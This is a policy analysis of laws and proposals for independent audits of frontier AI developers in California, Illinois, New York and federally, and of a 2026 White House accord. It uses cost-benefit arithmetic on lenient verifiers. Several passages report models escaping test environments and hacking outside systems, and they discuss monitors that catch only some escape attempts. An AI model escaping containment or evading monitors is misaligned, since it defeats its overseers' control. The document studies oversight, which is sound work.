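Fathom expects competition among IVOs to produce a "race to the top" in the quality of assessments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted the opposite, because certifiers competing for business have a reason to lower their standards. Which of them is right depends on what clients want and on how likely a lenient verifier is to get caught. Leniency pays if

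extra fees > chance of being caught × value of the license

where the extra fees are what remains after the cost of the work, and the value of the license is the future profit the verifier would lose with it.

Suppose three developers would fail an honest assessment, and a verifier would make $200,000 in profit from each one it passed. If caught, the verifier would lose its license, which is worth $5 million. Passing all three would earn $600,000, so it would be profitable unless the chance of being caught was at least 12%.

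If the state relies on complaints, the chance of exposure might be 2%, since few outsiders can tell a lenient assessment from a strict one. If the state instead re-checks a random fifth of all assessments, and a re-check exposes a lenient one half the time, each lenient pass has a 10% chance of exposure. The chance that at least one of the three is exposed is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

| Oversight | Chance of being caught | Value of license | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
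|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Re-checks that expose half of lenient passes | 27% | $5 million | $1.36 million | No |
| Re-checks that expose a tenth of lenient passes | 6% | $5 million | $294,000 | Yes |
| Re-checks that expose half, but a less valuable license | 27% | $1 million | $271,000 | Yes |

Re-checks can reverse the incentive to be lenient, but only if they can distinguish leniency from honest disagreement. That was possible for pollution readings in Gujarat but will be harder for many AI risks. The example also assumes that a verifier caught being lenient loses its license. If the state revoked the license in only a quarter of such cases, the expected loss in the second row would fall to about $339,000, and leniency would again be profitable.

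The last row is a particular problem for California. Because nobody needs an IVO, a designation may add little to a verifier's income, and a verifier with little to lose is hard to deter. More competition, which the theory relies on to improve private regulators, could make this worse. As more IVOs enter the market, fees and profits should fall, making each license less valuable and the threat of losing it less effective at keeping verifiers honest.

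A legal shield would also have made leniency more tempting to verifiers by increasing what developers would offer for it. In the earlier example, certification with a shield saved the developer $3.4 million a year. Developers that expect the most claims would gain the most from a shield, and they could easily offer more for a lenient pass. If each of the three lenient passes were worth $500,000 in profit to the verifier, leniency would earn $1.5 million and be profitable even with good re-checks. Removing the presumption therefore made the certificate less attractive to developers in general, especially those most likely to want a lenient verifier.

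Fathom's race to the top is still possible if developers want to impress someone who can judge the quality of an IVO's work. For example, a hospital that knew how often each IVO missed problems might ignore certificates from the lenient ones, and developers would then have to hire a strict one. SB 813 does not require IVOs to publish their miss rates or even their pass rates, so buyers will have to ask for them.

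Hadfield and Clark would make government responsible for checking that private regulators achieve the required outcomes. The signed law sets no such outcomes and does not require the agency to repeat any assessments. But the agency has until January 2028 to write its procedures for suspending IVOs, and it must consider doubts about their competence and integrity. It could probably use those procedures to introduce random re-checks or to test IVOs on models with planted faults, though it would need money and staff for either.

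## Illinois's compulsory annual audits of frontier developers

Unlike California, Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year but does not license or designate auditors. The requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state with such a requirement, and it acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

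The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's main safety rules, including the requirement to follow a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. A good result does not certify that any of the developer's models is safe.

### Which developers need an audit

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model needs an audit only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

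These thresholds spare small companies the cost, but neither measures danger directly. A well-funded laboratory that has not released a product may have little revenue. If a developer learned to train an equally capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26, the new model would fall outside the framework duty.

Outsiders can check who is covered more easily in Illinois than in New York City, where employers decide for themselves whether the bias audit law applies. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency before it operates a frontier model in the state, and the agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A journalist or a rival can see who is missing, but could overlook a company just above the computing threshold because outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model.

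### What the auditor examines and the public sees

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A hospital would therefore learn little from the audit about whether a model gives accurate medical advice.

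The auditor checks whether the developer has:

- written, published and followed its framework
- published the required information with each new model
- sent the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The act limits the audit to compliance with the section containing these duties, although the law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections.

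The auditor comes closest to judging safety when checking compliance with the rule on false statements. If a developer publicly claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor must consider whether that claim is misleading. A claim that was reasonable and made in good faith does not break the rule, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and possible improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

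Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. A developer therefore cannot lawfully hide an unfavorable report. But the developer makes the redactions, and even the state is entitled only to the redacted version. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not address a developer dismissing its auditor partway through.

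### A weak framework and a demanding one

Illinois requires audits of whether a developer follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls these compliance reviews and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

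Suppose two companies promise to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. Company A promises 300 independent trials and runs all of them. Company B promises 3,000 but releases its model after 2,700. Neither finds a harmful response.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials promised | 300 | 3,000 |
| Trials run | 300 | 2,700 |
| Harmful responses | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Below about 1% | Below about 0.11% |
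| Finding on this promise | Complied | Deviated |

Company B has much stronger evidence of safety, because its results support a limit nine times lower, but only Company B gets an adverse finding. A customer who compared the audit results without reading the frameworks could easily choose the wrong supplier.

Company B could avoid the same finding next year by promising only 2,500 trials. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody would have to approve it. Cooley warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives companies another reason to promise less. The risk of criticism from competitors, journalists and researchers is probably the main restraint on companies weakening their frameworks.

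The law firm Akerman loosely compares the act to federal securities law, because the act requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the models. Disclosure can work for specialists who can tell a strong framework from a weak one, but most business customers will need someone to interpret the framework for them.

### Required topics and "substantial" compliance

The act requires a framework to cover ten topics, so Company A could not publish one that covered only biological weapons tests. The topics include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the risks, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight.

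But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A company could set its danger thresholds very high or plan to use outside assessors only occasionally, and the auditor would have no stricter standard to apply.

An earlier version of the bill apparently banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The technology trade association NetChoice objected to the ban in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), asking whether a 0.1% or 0.01% risk would be reasonable. The objection was sound, because auditors could not have applied an undefined limit consistently. But the enacted text omits the ban altogether, so the act has no general rule on when a model is too dangerous to release.

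The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the act does not define. If a developer kept 19 of its 20 commitments, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might consider the broken commitment too important to excuse. The penalty clause does not contain the word "substantially", so the attorney general could still try to penalize a developer for a deviation that its auditor thought minor.

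Another problem is that a company can comply with a vague commitment without doing anything. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in which Anthropic says it "may" seek outside expert input before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. They recommend "if-then" commitments that specify what would trigger a consultation, and suggest that reviewers identify any promises that are too vague to check.

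### How thorough the audit has to be

Homewood and colleagues set out three designs for a compliance review. The table compares the lightest and the most thorough with the Illinois requirements.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Large accounting firm and domain experts | Any competent third party without a financial interest |
| Evidence | Published documents and organization charts | Also internal records, interviews and technical systems | All materials reasonably necessary |
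| Method | Check the framework as written | Turn it into a detailed set of controls | Auditor chooses, but must assess internal controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | A summary, with details for key stakeholders | A summary and a redacted report |
| Effect of noncompliance | No delay | Delay certain actions until key areas comply | No required delay |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every year |

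Turning a framework into controls means replacing a general promise with steps that someone can check. For example, the promise "We protect our model weights" might become a rule that two people must approve each copy and a manager must review the access records every week. The middle design uses a lighter version of this method and pairs an accounting firm with a model evaluation firm.

Illinois's act is close to the comprehensive design on publication and timing, but it leaves much of the rest to the auditor. One firm might accept documents and a few interviews while another insists on inspecting the monitoring software, and both audits could satisfy the act. Buyers and regulators will therefore have to read an audit's description of its methods before relying on its conclusion.

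The developer can restrict how the auditor works, for example by requiring it to read documents on the premises without copying them. Such restrictions address a real security concern. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. But tight limits on note-taking will make it harder for an auditor to compare hundreds of records.

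Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a release. The act protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. A change to Illinois's Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose violations in good faith and does not limit whom they may tell, so it probably covers disclosures to an auditor. An employee who tells the auditor about a danger that breaks no rule has less certain protection.

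### Whether anyone can do these audits

The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that the act "describes a profession that does not exist", because no license, registry or disciplinary board backs these requirements. They co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if such a profession grew, but their description is accurate.

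NetChoice goes further and argues that compliance is impossible because no recognized standards exist for auditing the safety of frontier models. It asked lawmakers to remove the audit requirement or delay it until a study showed that the auditors and standards existed. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, which is some evidence that the companies most affected expect they can comply.

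The necessary skills exist, but different professions have them. Homewood and colleagues, who include authors from METR, rated the candidates in 2025:

| | Large accounting firms | Security auditors | Model evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | Low | High |
| Risk management | High | High | Medium |
| Compliance reviews | High | Medium | Low |
| Handling sensitive information | High | High | Medium |

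A developer might promise in its framework to test for dangerous cyber abilities before each release and to protect the model weights strongly. An accountant can confirm that the test took place on time and that the right manager approved the release. A security auditor can try to gain access to the weights. A model evaluator can judge whether the test was hard enough to reveal those abilities.

A joint team could do all three, though Homewood and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake. The act lets an accounting firm lead the audit and hire AI specialists on contract. That is probably the easiest way to start, but the specialists will need enough influence to challenge the accountants' conclusions.

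The Malackowskis also suggest that the conflict-of-interest rule excludes evaluators with research relationships with developers. But the act forbids only a "financial interest" in the other party, a term it does not define. Shares would clearly count, but an unpaid research agreement might not. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, such as consulting, although that could give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

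Auditors' training may be a bigger problem than their number. If ten developers qualified and each audit took eight people six months, the audits would require the equivalent of 40 full-time auditors, a modest share of the few hundred outside assessors estimated by Brundage and colleagues. However, few of those assessors have audited a company's compliance, and some would have conflicts of interest.

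Other states may help establish who is competent to audit AI, but mostly after the Illinois audits begin. California's auditor registry does not have to open until 2029. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

Licensing would not strengthen weak frameworks. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that independent verification requires a standard "set by someone other than the entity under review". Illinois sets the topics, but the developer writes most of the standard.

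### Penalties and payment

The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit, publish a required document or follow the company's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the act gives injured people no new right to sue.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. That penalty is also about equal to the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit estimated in AVERI's proposal. A company that cared only about money might be tempted to skip its first audit, although the higher penalty for a repeat violation and the damage to its reputation should discourage this.

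The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire the same one every year, which leaves the auditor with the usual incentive to be lenient. The act bars fees that depend on the result but contains no penalty for an auditor who misses a violation. Illinois already charges large developers for the state's administrative costs under the act, and it could use a similar levy to pay auditors from a central pool, as in the Gujarat trial.

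### New York's verifier bills

New York lawmakers earlier removed a requirement for third-party reviews of safety plans from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, before sending the bill to the governor, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. The requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

State senator Andrew Gounardes has since tried to add annual verification to the law. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and its identical companion, New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would require a check on whether a developer has followed its own framework. The Illinois act does too, but the New York bills differ from it on several important points.

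| | Illinois act | New York bills |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | A competent auditor without a financial interest | Until 2029, anyone without a financial stake; then only verifiers the state accredits |
| Vague promises | No specific duty to identify them | Verifier must report where the framework needs more detail |
| Who publishes the findings | Developer, within 30 days | Verifier, within 60 days |
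| What the state can see | Redacted report | Unredacted report on request |

Under the New York bills, the public summary would come from the verifier rather than the company, and officials could check what it leaves out. The verifier would also have to report whether the developer's redactions were lawful and its statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. Illinois is stricter at first, because the New York bills would not require verifiers to prove their competence until accreditation becomes compulsory in 2029.

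Neither bill has become law. The Senate sent S10373 to its Internet and Technology Committee on May 15, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) showed no vote on it by late July. The Assembly introduced A11636 on July 29 and referred it to the Committee on Science and Technology. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

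Gounardes has also proposed a bill to address weak frameworks. It would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The office would have to define the kind of limit that NetChoice called unworkable in Illinois, but it could revise its definition as knowledge improved more easily than legislators could amend a statute. This bill was also still in committee.

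In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a broader proposal, the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Depending on their criteria, the examiners could judge whether a company's precautions were good enough as well as whether it had kept its promises. The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, including those with no product to sell.

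## Federal bills and the White House accord of 2026

A federal law could suspend Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

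The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In the same week, President Trump signed an executive order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, Insurance Journal reported. On September 29, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls.

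| | Great American AI Act (draft) | June executive order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | Private organizations with a federal license | Government agencies | An outside auditor or evaluator the company hires |
| What they check | Compliance, and whether the developer's safety framework is adequate | Cybersecurity | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who sees the result | A federal agency, and state attorneys general who ask for it | The agencies | A committee of the company's board |
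| Who can stop a release | A court, if an attorney general sues over a violation | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, turns part of the Obernolte–Trahan draft into a stand-alone bill. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the act proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

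### Licensed verifiers under the Great American AI Act

The draft uses California's term, independent verification organization (IVO), for a much stronger system. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would license IVOs and could revoke the license of any that seriously compromised its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office gives CAISI a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers. That would pay for the kind of oversight that neither Illinois nor California has funded.

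Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would need their first audit within a year of the law's enactment. Like an Illinois auditor, the IVO would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, but it would also assess whether the framework was good enough. An Illinois auditor could only confirm that Company A, in the earlier example, had run the 300 weapons tests it promised, while an IVO could report that 300 were too few.

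Judging adequacy requires a standard, and the draft refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which raises the question NetChoice asked in Illinois about how small a risk has to be. A law can define what the IVO must look for without making the risk easier to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

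The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the fullest comparison of the draft with state laws. Developers would have to show IVOs unredacted material but could set reasonable security conditions. Each report would cover the IVO's methods, the limits on its work, the company's internal controls and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness".

Even an audit every six months can miss new versions of a model. METR tested three versions of Claude Mythos between June and September 2026. To address this, the draft would let CAISI's director order an extra audit, for example after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. An IVO might also have to issue a supplemental report if new information, such as an unexpected ability, cast doubt on its earlier finding.

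The schedule would strain the supply of auditors. In the earlier example of ten developers, where each audit takes six months, every team would have to start its next audit as soon as it finished the last. The work would occupy 80 people full-time instead of 40.

IVOs would send their reports to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. The public would see each developer's framework and a report on each new model, but the sponsors' summary does not provide for a public version of the audit. Officials would get more than they do under the Illinois act, which entitles even the state only to a redacted report. A hospital choosing an AI supplier, however, could get less than under that act. A developer might agree to show a customer its audit, but would have little reason to if the result was bad.

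### Who pays the IVO and who can sue it

Developers would "retain" an IVO, so an IVO could still hope to win repeat business by being lenient. The pooled funding that Anthropic has suggested would weaken this incentive, and CAISI could raise the money through its power to collect fees from large developers.

The threat of losing a license should be a stronger deterrent under the federal draft than in California, where nobody needs an IVO and a designation may be worth little. The draft would require every large developer to buy audits from a small group of licensed firms, so a license could be worth millions of dollars a year.

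However, the draft removes another source of discipline for verifiers, the threat of lawsuits. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, IVOs would be immune from claims over losses caused by an AI model they had audited, so people harmed by the model could not sue the verifier the way women sued PIP's certifier.

The practical argument for immunity is that few firms would take the work without it. If an IVO earns $2 million from an audit and faces a 0.2% chance of a $1 billion claim after a catastrophe, the expected cost of that claim equals its entire fee. But full immunity also protects firms that audited carelessly. Lawmakers could instead keep firms in the market by capping their liability, or by protecting only those that had done the audit with reasonable care.

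Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 200 days without an IVO could owe $200 million. In Illinois, the maximum would be $1 million if a court treated the whole period as a first violation. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless suggests that the federal penalties may be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. That could matter to a company with several violations at once, but the federal fine for a long delay would probably be far larger.

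### What would happen to state laws

The draft would stop states from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists this preemption of state law among the draft's key provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to most affect the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI, so New York City's bias audits of hiring software should remain in force.

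If the draft became law unchanged on July 1, 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audit duty from January 2028, and the first federal audits would be due by July 2028. The public would wait up to six months longer for the first audit, but the audits would then be more frequent and cover more. The ban on state laws would end in July 2030, and developers could then have to satisfy both Illinois and CAISI unless Congress extended the ban.

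Some laws will be hard to classify. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public concerns deployment, which states may regulate. But if complying requires training the model differently, a developer could argue that the rule regulates development. Courts might need years to settle such cases, and the ban lasts only three years.

This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the move toward a national standard. But the consumer group Public Citizen objected to leaving oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections, and complained that the draft ignored harms such as housing discrimination and deepfakes. The second complaint is weaker, because states could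 still regulate those uses of AI.

House Democrats' commission on AI also criticized the draft, saying it did not meet the "enormity" of the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House wants Congress to override state AI rules but has been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Industry likes the override, and the requirements would replace the state protections it removes.

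Several developers say they want outside checks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the House draft agree less on independent verification than Fathom suggests when it describes them as converging. In Fathom's model, one body builds the system, another tests it and a third sets the standard, and companies opt in to gain legal clarity and a signal of trust. The House draft would make verification compulsory. The accord is voluntary, like Fathom's model, but the developer that builds the system also sets most of the standard and chooses the tester.

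### The accord's four layers

The accord has no legal force and is two pages long, one of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Meta had refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice. Amazon and Microsoft signed the European code but did not sign the accord.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

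1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

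The accord uses the word "should" for its layers, so Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) is too strong in saying that the document "mandates" them. The layers are still more than suggestions, because the accord ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

The layers address real weaknesses. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached outside their test environments. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do little if managers ignore it, so having it report directly to the board is a sensible remedy.

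In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended. Suppose its software is meant to flag one in five attempts by a model to leave its test environment, and does so. The software is operating as intended even though it misses the other four. A good auditor would point this out, but the accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the controls are strong enough.

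The accord also creates no penalty, no enforcer and no duty to publish what the auditor finds. According to the accord, the four layers will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. The company may gain that confidence from reading the reports, but customers and the public will have to rely on knowing that an audit took place. That is weak evidence unless they know how good the auditor is, as the miss-rate arithmetic showed.

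Ordinary law might fill part of the gap. A company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls could face a deception claim. Such a claim would depend on what the company had told them, and would be much harder to bring against a company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings.

### Dates for hiring, none for finishing

The signatories set their first deadlines at a meeting on December 3, 2026, with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. SpaceX took part in place of xAI. The dates below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

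| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

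Dates make a voluntary promise easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. As The Jerusalem Post reports it, the White House announcement does not name an auditor chosen by any of the six companies.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. Even the lightest audit in AVERI's proposal takes a few weeks to a few months. An auditor hired on December 31 would have 31 days before the board committee is due to meet, so the committee may have to review compliance without outside findings. A second meeting would then matter more than the first, but the companies have not announced a date for one.

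The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired that early could prevent mistakes by advising on the standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" also makes the auditor's role less clear. If the auditor's monitoring becomes one of the company's controls, someone else will have to check whether it works.

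A simple solution would be to have one firm advise and another audit, but this may be hard to arrange when six companies are looking for scarce auditors in the same month.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define independence or set qualifications or rules for handling conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

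One company could give an evaluation team six months, access to its records and the right to choose what to examine, while another could pay a consulting firm to spend a week reading policies that the firm helped write. Both would have an external auditor by December 31. Because neither has to publish the auditor's scope or method, a customer could not tell which company had taken more care.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, the kind of service her article recommends. Rules that favored accredited firms could bring Schellman clients and exclude nonprofits such as METR, which have far more experience testing frontier models. But her main point is correct and can be checked against the accord's text. She also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

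Some of her remedies would cost little. Auditors could disclose their business with the client before starting work and state what they had left out of the audit. The companies could adopt such rules themselves, because the accord commits them to regular meetings on standards and best practices. Independent review of the auditors' work would be harder to arrange without a body like CAISI, and the signatories would have to agree to pay for the review.

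### The case for voluntary commitments

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That morning he had promised not to "stifle" AI. His adviser David Sacks described the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The administration's legislative framework also seeks to promote innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

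Part of this case is strong. Developers know their models best, and an executive who signs a public promise will find it harder to deny responsibility later. A voluntary accord is also fast. The companies agreed on deadlines about two months after signing. The House draft would have required no audit before June 2027, even if it had become law on the day of its release. Companies can revise their controls as models change without waiting for Congress, and lawmakers can learn from the results before deciding what to require. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

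At the White House, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument for safety: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." But safety earns trust only if customers can tell which companies are safe. Since the accord lets companies keep their audits private, the most careful signatory may earn no more trust than the least careful.

Self-policing is also least reliable when keeping a promise becomes expensive. A company may willingly pay for an auditor but later resist a finding that would delay its most profitable model. Public opinion is another obstacle for the administration. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

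The administration may not be a neutral judge of whether the companies keep their word. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord for the company. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a good reason to publish the auditors' findings, though it doesn't show that officials will overlook a broken promise. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

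### Who could stop a release

Under the accord, unfavorable audit results go to the company's board, which could hold back the model but does not have to. The June order gives agencies up to 30 days to test a model before organizations outside the government receive it. Officials could use that time to prepare defenses, but developers take part voluntarily and can release the model regardless of the test results.

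The House draft goes further, though indirectly. A developer could publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so nobody would have to approve the model first. If an IVO later found a violation, it could refer the case to the federal attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had asked for referrals, who could then seek an injunction in court. CAISI could revoke the IVO's license or order another audit, but the sponsors' summary doesn't list a power for CAISI to hold back a model.

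In June 2026, Amodei compared AI with aviation, where an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. The US regulator can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. But it acted only after two crashes of a plane that Boeing had largely certified itself, so a government veto is no substitute for independent checking. The House draft provides for independent checkers, but its weakness is that it gives the government no veto.

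A dedicated safety board has some support in both parties. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has a bill to create an AI Safety Board, and Trump said on the day of the accord that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Such a board could stop a release only if Congress gave it that power or the developers agreed to obey it.

Any body with a veto will sometimes block a safe model. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are faulty, and the auditor misses 30% of the faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Banning every system that failed would stop 70 faulty systems and 45 sound ones. Suppose instead that a fail led only to a temporary hold and a second test, with the same error rates and independent errors.

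| Rule | Faulty systems blocked | Sound systems blocked | Faulty systems released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after one fail | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Ban after two fails | 49 | 2 | 51 |

The second test passes nearly all the sound systems but also lets through 21 more faulty ones. That is probably a good trade if the fault would annoy customers, but a regulator might reasonably prefer to delay 45 sound models if the fault could help someone build a biological weapon, especially if the developers of the sound models could show within weeks that the auditor was wrong.

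## Certificates and insurance for business customers

A business customer can stop a bad AI product more easily than a government can, by not buying it, but must first recognize that the product is bad. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained this problem using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price that reflects average quality, which is too low for the owner of a good car. Those owners withdraw, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

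In a hypothetical market for AI agents that process invoices, a sound agent is worth $100,000 to a customer and costs $65,000 to build and support, while a faulty one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the agents are sound and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of sound agents then lose at least $5,000 on each sale and eventually leave the market.

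A certificate that costs $5,000 might keep them in the market. In the table below, every vendor applies and 95% of sound agents pass on each attempt.

| | What a customer will pay for a certified agent | Careful vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate exists | $60,000 (uncertified) | –$5,000 |
| The certifier misses 30% of faulty agents | $80,800 | $10,800 |
| The certifier misses 95% of faulty agents | $60,000 | –$10,000 |
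| Each certifier misses 30%, but vendors can try three | $68,300 | –$1,700 |

The better certifier makes careful work profitable. The empty certificate leaves careful vendors worse off than before, because they pay for it and customers rightly ignore it. In the last row, a careless vendor that fails goes to another certifier without disclosing the failure. If the certifiers' errors are independent, three attempts raise its chance of passing from 30% to 66%, which makes careful vendors unprofitable again.

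These prices apply when customers know how often the certifier misses faults. If they mistake an empty certificate for a good one, they will pay $80,800 for agents worth $60,000 on average, and the careless vendors will make most of the profit.

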